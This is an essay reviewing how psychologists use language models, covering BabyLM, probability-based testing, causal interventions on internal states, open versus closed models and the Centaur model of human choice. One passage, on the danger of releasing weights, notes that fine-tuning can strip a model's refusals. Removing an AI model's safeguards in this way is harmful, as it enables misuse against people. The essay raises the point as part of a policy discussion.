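Words missing from the model's training sample made up only 6% of the test but accounted for about 95% of the advantage. They included names and household terms, along with some transcription errors, so each model may not have picked up a family's way of talking more broadly. A much simpler program that counts sequences of up to five words found nearly the same pattern of which households resembled which (r = 0.91). Without that comparison, researchers could easily have credited the neural network with learning something deeper. Feng and Frank also write that models like GPT-2 "are not cognitive models of children". They use them as general statistical learners to see what the data alone can teach, a more modest use than Frank's 2023 commentary might suggest.

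### The BabyLM competition

The largest group working with human-scale data takes part in BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023. Entrants train the best model they can on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Feng and colleagues instead keep the model design fixed and vary the data. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that the 2026 edition would add a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), that year's tests cover grammar and knowledge, and also compare models with people's reading times and with the ages at which children learn words.

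A network with no built-in grammar can learn a fair amount of it from about as many words as a child might hear. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the top scores on the competition's leaderboard in early May 2026 for BLiMP, a harder set of sentence pairs than Zorro. The best English score was 80.75%, from about 100 million words, and the best Dutch score was 81.70%, from 50 million.

Still, competitors want to win, and the methods that win may have little to do with how children learn. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe the model that led the multilingual track when they submitted it. They used an LLM to summarise the English training text and translate it into the other two languages. The resulting text is human-scale in length, but the LLM that produced it was trained on vastly more text than any child encounters, and some of what it learned may have carried over. The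 same concern applies to TinyDialogues.

Researchers can run all these experiments without the weights of anyone else's model. They need text they can inspect and change, training code, and enough computing power to train many small networks.

### Reading probabilities instead of asking

Weights matter more when researchers want to find out what an existing model has learned. A prompted answer is an imperfect guide, because a correct answer depends on how the model processes the question as well as on what it has learned. Developmental psychologists call such extra difficulties task demands, as when a three-year-old who knows the answer fails because the question was confusing.

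Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights on demanding and easy versions of tasks. For grammar, they used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, they showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. In the easy version, they asked no question and checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. They made the same comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For number puzzles and trick questions, they compared having the model write out an answer with using its probabilities to choose among fixed options.

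The easy version generally gave better results, though its advantage shrank as models grew in every task except the trick questions, one of four. When prompted about grammar, some of the smaller models did little better than guessing, even though they assigned the right sentence a higher probability much more often than chance. Hu and Frank also tested ten saved versions of OLMo from different points in its training. On number puzzles and word prediction, the easy version showed the ability earlier in training. A researcher who only prompted the models could have mistaken the point when OLMo learned to handle the question for the point when it learned the skill.

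In 2023, Katzir found that GPT-4 preferred an ungrammatical sentence. Hu and Frank list that test among those that rely on prompting, so the failure may partly reflect how the question was asked. They needed the probability of each word for their own study, so they couldn't include closed models. Researchers can get these probabilities without the weights if the developer provides them. The 2023 false-belief study got them from text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI has since withdrawn.

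Some of Hu and Frank's test items were probably in the models' training data. They argued that this mattered little, since they were comparing two methods on the same items and had no strong reason to expect contamination to favour one. I'm less sure, because memorising a passage might help a model continue it more than it helps the model answer a question about it, which would favour word prediction. Researchers could check this for Pythia and OLMo, whose training text is public.

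### Replacing part of a model's internal state

Probabilities show which outputs a model favours but not how it computes them. To test a hypothesis about that computation, researchers can run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the state from another input, and see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Frank's 2023 commentary cites one such method, from Geiger, Wu and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023).

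One of their toy examples is small enough to work through. A network takes two inputs, a and b, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to report whether both are true. It computes two internal values:

h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b

h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs. Suppose someone guesses that the network stores a in h₁. To test this, we can run the network on a = 0, b = 1, but replace h₁ with 0.60, its value when a = 1, b = 1. If the guess were right, the network would behave as if both inputs were true. The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false", and the guess is wrong.

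The network does store a and b separately, but it spreads each across h₁ and h₂. If we treat these as coordinates on a plane and rotate the axes by 20 degrees, one new axis holds exactly a and the other exactly b, and the replacement works. Geiger and colleagues' method searches for such a rotation automatically. It scores a hypothesis by the share of replacements that produce the predicted output.

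Geiger and colleagues applied it to a task psychologists have used to study relational reasoning. The network is given two pairs of items and has to output yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one does. A person might first decide whether each pair matches and then compare the two decisions. Geiger and colleagues found internal states that behaved exactly like those two decisions, with a score of 100%. They also got 100% on a second task, where a language model seemed to hold a state for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". When they looked closer, that state was only a record of the two words side by side, so even a perfect score can support the wrong description of what a network represents.

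Later work has made this worry more general. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that several different algorithms can pass the test on the same small network, so such explanations need not be unique. Interventions are good at ruling out hypotheses, but when one hypothesis passes, others that nobody has tried may pass too.

Researchers could use the same technique on the story about John and the book. They would run a model on two versions, one where John sees the move and one where he doesn't, copy a candidate "John's belief" state from one to the other, and check whether the answer switches between "basket" and "box". If the same state also worked in stories with new plots and wording, memorisation would be a poor explanation for the model's answers. Trott and colleagues suggest looking for mechanisms that recur across scenarios. This test requires the model's weights but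 not its training data.

### The abilities that small models lack

Models with the most informative training data are often less interesting to test because they lack abilities that researchers want to study. Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human-like amounts of text had no in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. Children do this when they learn a board game. BabyLM entrants have since become much better at grammar, but models trained on BabyView transcripts still score near chance on questions about everyday facts.

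Among the models that Trott and colleagues tested on false-belief stories, a tenfold increase in the number of weights was associated with about 8 percentage points more accuracy, and the models that did best were trained on far more text than any person could read. Their success shows that some sensitivity to beliefs can come from text, but not whether the number of words a child encounters would be enough. A small model trained on that many words would probably fail, and the failure would be hard to interpret. The text might lack something that children get from sight or conversation, the network might be too small, or a different kind of network might have succeeded with the same words.

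## How open a model must be, and the case for using closed ones

A psychologist who wants to study an ability that small models lack has to use a bigger model, and the most capable ones are closed. Researchers disagree about when using a closed model is acceptable, and those who want open models disagree about how open they must be. Frank is somewhere in the middle. The 2023 rules for treating chat models as "non-human subjects" are based on the assumption that psychologists will go on testing closed systems, but in 2025 Frank and Goodman called for human-scale training data, which is more than most advocates of open models ask for.

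### Can a commercial product be a scientific object?

The linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) take the hardest line. In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, they call today's LLMs "a corporate product, not a scientific one". Companies hide the details to stay ahead of competitors, and announce new models in press releases instead of peer-reviewed papers. Their staff also keep correcting errors that users report, which helps customers but makes it harder for scientists to find out why the errors occurred. Kodner and colleagues compare these companies to used-car dealers, whose claims about their cars nobody trusts, and add that LLMs have no equivalent of an independent vehicle history report.

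Scientists often use commercial products, such as brain scanners, but they need to be able to check how a product works and keep it from changing. Llama is a product too, but Meta can't alter a copy on a university's computer. Kodner and colleagues accept that open models solve some of these problems, but point out that Llama 2 was much less open than its marketing implied, because its documentation was poor and researchers had little or no access to its training data.

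Kodner and colleagues also object that nobody understands LLMs well enough for them to serve as a theory of language, and openness doesn't answer that objection. Like Katzir's objections, it counts against Piantadosi much more than against Frank. Kodner and colleagues accept that a neural network can help scientists choose between hypotheses that come from other sources.

They also found a flaw in BLiMP, the grammar test used to evaluate BabyLM entries. In two-thirds of its items on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the verb always agrees with the first noun in the sentence. Any model, including a fully open one, could therefore get a perfect score on these items by learning only to match the verb to the first noun, without representing the structure of the sentence.

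### Open models as the default

For *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025), Binz, Alaniz and colleagues invited four groups of scientists to give their views. The group led by the cognitive scientist Eric Schulz wants open-source models to become the main tool of scientific inquiry. While revising a paper, they found that they could no longer reproduce their own first results, probably because the provider had changed the model. They also cite confidentiality, since a lab that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send private text to a company.

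A second group, led by Marco Marelli, argued that scientists should favour more transparent systems, and noted that the makers of older language models had been clear about how they designed and trained them. Emily Bender's group doubted that LLMs of any kind were the right tool for most research. They preferred small models built for and tested on a single task, which are easier to interpret. That is good advice for work such as sorting documents, but it suits Frank's purpose less well, because a model designed for one task can't show what a general learner picks up from language.

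Schulz's group wrote that open-source models give researchers "full control over all aspects of the model", and gave Llama 2 and Mixtral as examples. Researchers can control how these models run, but they don't know what data the models were trained on because the developers haven't published it.

### Matching the model to the research goal

Michaelov and colleagues argue that how much access a researcher needs depends on the claim being made. They count a model as open-weight only if it comes with enough code and documentation to compute the probability of every possible next token.

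| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Show that some system can do a task (existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the provider fixes the version | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from hidden prompts, filters and tools | Yes |
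| Explain a model's behaviour from its outputs | Only if the provider also supplies information such as word probabilities | Yes |
| Explain it from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may also take training data or code |

An example from Michaelov and colleagues shows why researchers need a model's probabilities. Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with something. A researcher wants to know whether a model gives a higher probability to "leaves", which would work, than to "water", which wouldn't. If the model's most probable continuation is "clothes", its text output doesn't show how it ranks the other two. Asking the model to state the probabilities doesn't help much, because the numbers it writes may not match the ones it computes. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no current closed model that let users look up the probability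 of any word they chose, as the original GPT-3 had.

The table slightly overstates how useful open weights are. In a checklist for authors in the same paper, Michaelov and colleagues say that anyone who wants to explain why a model behaves as it does needs enough information about its design, including its training data, to rule out other causes. Psychologists should probably follow the checklist, since they usually care about the cause. Michaelov and colleagues also recommend that reviewers be ready to reject work that uses a closed model without justifying its conclusions.

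These goals all concern claims about models, but Frank also wants to make claims about people. Suppose GPT-4 passes a false-belief test. A closed model is enough for an existence proof that some system can pass. The claim that a learner can acquire this ability from text is about the cause, so a researcher has to rule out memorised answers and the company's later training. The claim that a child could acquire it from the language children hear is also about quantity, so testing it requires a model trained on a known, human-scale amount of text. Testing whether the model passes by keeping track of what a character believes requires access to the weights. Frank's aim therefore depends mostly on the kinds of access that companies are least likely to give, and for questions about learning, "openly accessible" has to mean fully open.

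### What closed models offer

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2024) make the best case for studying closed models. They point to evidence that some abilities appear only at extreme scale, and warn that researchers can't count on findings from smaller open models to hold for the largest systems. They still dislike the secrecy around closed models, and describe many of the most exciting results about commercial LLMs as essentially anecdotes, which other labs can't reproduce. They cite Frank among the researchers calling for better practice.

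The team that built Centaur, the model of human choices, ran into a version of this problem when they trained a smaller model in the same way, starting from a Llama with 8 billion weights instead of 70 billion. The smaller model predicted people's choices well in experiments close to the ones it had trained on, but was less reliable in unfamiliar ones.

Millière and Buckner were thinking of research on explainability and safety, where people need to understand the large commercial systems themselves, whereas Frank's project is to understand people. A finding about a small model that doesn't hold for the latest commercial one might still hold for people, who, like the small model, learn from far less text. So the case for using closed models because they are more capable is strongest for abilities that no open model has.

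Michaelov and colleagues reply that reported performance alone is generally a bad reason to choose a closed model, because outsiders can't compare it fairly with others. This seems too strict where the gap is large. If a closed model solves fresh problems that every open model fails, hidden prompts are unlikely to account for all the difference. The psychologist still gets only an existence proof and a standard for measuring open models, a use that Michaelov and colleagues accept.

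Closed models are the right choice for studying how people respond to them. Hundreds of millions of people talk to commercial chatbots, and a psychologist studying whether those conversations change people's beliefs should use a chatbot that people use. The same goes for research on harm. In such studies the LLM is part of the participant's environment, like an advertisement or a television programme, so researchers don't have to claim that it resembles a mind.

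Closed models are also convenient, since they need no special hardware and are often cheap or free. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models*, note that much behavioural research still relies on them and suggest requiring researchers to justify their choice of model. Convenience matters to a small lab, but it doesn't strengthen a weak inference, and several companies now host open-weight models at low prices.

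### Centaur, an open-weight model with unknown training text

Centaur shows how much researchers can do with open weights and what they still can't find out. According to The New York Times (2025), Marcel Binz could at first only play with LLMs because companies kept the code private. In 2023, Meta released a Llama model that scientists could download and modify.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including each participant's choices in order, and trained the model to predict those choices. They left the original weights unchanged and trained extra ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

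The team held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They measured −log P(choice), the same surprisal that researchers use for words, averaged over the choices people made.

| Model | Average surprisal | Typical probability given to the person's actual choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 64% |
| Specialised cognitive models | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama without the extra training | 0.58 | 56% |

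(The percentages are e raised to the power of minus the surprisal.) The improvement is modest but consistent, since Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. After training on a game in which people choose spaceships to look for treasure, it also predicted choices in a version with magic carpets. It predicted answers to logic questions based on a law school admission test better than plain Llama did, although its extra training had included no experiments on logical reasoning.

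Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, told the newspaper that Centaur was the first model able to do all these tasks just as a human subject would. Guest called prediction "a red herring", and Lupyan said the goal was understanding. Binz agreed that Centaur didn't yet point to a new theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanisms. The paper also argues that the same method could fit any behavioural data, even from non-humans. Centaur does seem tuned to people. In one set of games, it predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with 35%. But that shows only what Centaur learned from human data, and another model trained on the artificial player's moves might predict those just as well.

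*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* adds the philosophical objection that Centaur's supporters seem to assume functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on what a system does, not on what it is made of. Wulff and Mata report the more practical problem that small changes in a task's wording can disrupt Centaur's performance.

The team best answers the charge that Centaur explains nothing with an example of how they used it. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues used another LLM, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a description of what people were doing. According to this description, they picked the product with more positive ratings and broke ties by trusting the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure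 of fit where lower is better, against Centaur's 72.5. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. In these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new formula that combined the two considerations scored 71.7, so it predicts as well as Centaur in a form that anyone can read.

That is a good use of a model that nobody fully understands, and unlike claims about human learning, it doesn't depend on where Centaur's ability came from. Binz and colleagues published the extra weights, the code and the experimental data, but they couldn't publish the text Llama was trained on, which Meta has described only in general terms. It came to about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 250,000 times the number of words that a child in a talkative home hears by age five.

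The team checked whether Llama had memorised the experiments by looking for passages that it predicted suspiciously well, and found no sign of it. This kind of check can detect exact wording, but it could miss a textbook that describes an experiment and how people usually behave in it. Many of the experiments are classics, so such descriptions are probably in the training data. Nobody outside Meta can tell how much of Centaur's success comes from the ten million choices and how much from accounts of psychology already in Llama's training data. A lab could find out more by giving a fully open model the same extra training and then searching its original training text for each experiment.

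### The danger of releasing weights

Centaur also illustrates the main safety objection to open weights. If a few researchers can turn Llama into a model of human choices in five days on one processor, other people can use similar methods to train away a model's refusal to help with crimes. A company can monitor the users of a closed model, block some of them and fix weaknesses. Once it releases the weights, it can't take them back or see how people use them.

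One worry about open models is cybercrime. In 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. Cheap open models could plausibly make some of those attacks easier, but so could closed models, which attackers might reach through stolen or resold accounts. Withholding weights would therefore give only partial protection.

The objection is serious for the most capable models, but it hardly applies to the small ones needed to study Frank's questions about learning. A network trained on 100 million words or fewer has trouble with everyday facts and is useless for breaking into a computer system. Studies of more advanced abilities need larger models, but psychologists can use ones that developers have already released, which gives attackers nothing new. It would be much harder to defend a demand that companies publish the weights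 of their best models, but Frank's argument doesn't depend on that.

Supervised access to closed models might meet researchers' needs, and the technology for it largely exists. In the United States, the National Deep Inference Fabric, which Michaelov and colleagues recommend, runs open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers read or replace the models' internal states remotely for free. A company could offer something similar for a closed model, and could also let approved researchers search its training data.

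Supervised access would allow most of the experiments that need only probabilities or internal states, including the one that swaps "John's belief" between two stories. For studying abilities that exist only in closed models, it would be a large improvement on a chat window. It would add very little to research on how children learn, because researchers couldn't retrain the model on different text. The company would also decide who gets access and for how long, so a sceptical reader without permission couldn't check the result.

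### What researchers can use in late 2026

In March 2026, Michaelov and colleagues named Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models available. None of them is close to the most capable models. The largest OLMo 3 model, from November 2025, has 32 billion weights. In September 2025, Swiss universities and a national computing centre released Apertus, another fully open model, which has 70 billion. Both models are large enough for many studies of reasoning and of how models represent beliefs.

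The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which generally don't publish their training data. These models are some months behind the best publicly available closed models, and further behind the ones that the leading American companies keep to themselves. This gap matters a great deal to businesses but less to psychologists, who can often wait for an open-weight model that has a newly reported ability before studying how that ability works internally. Waiting for a fully open model with the same ability takes longer, and there is no guarantee that anyone will pay to train one.
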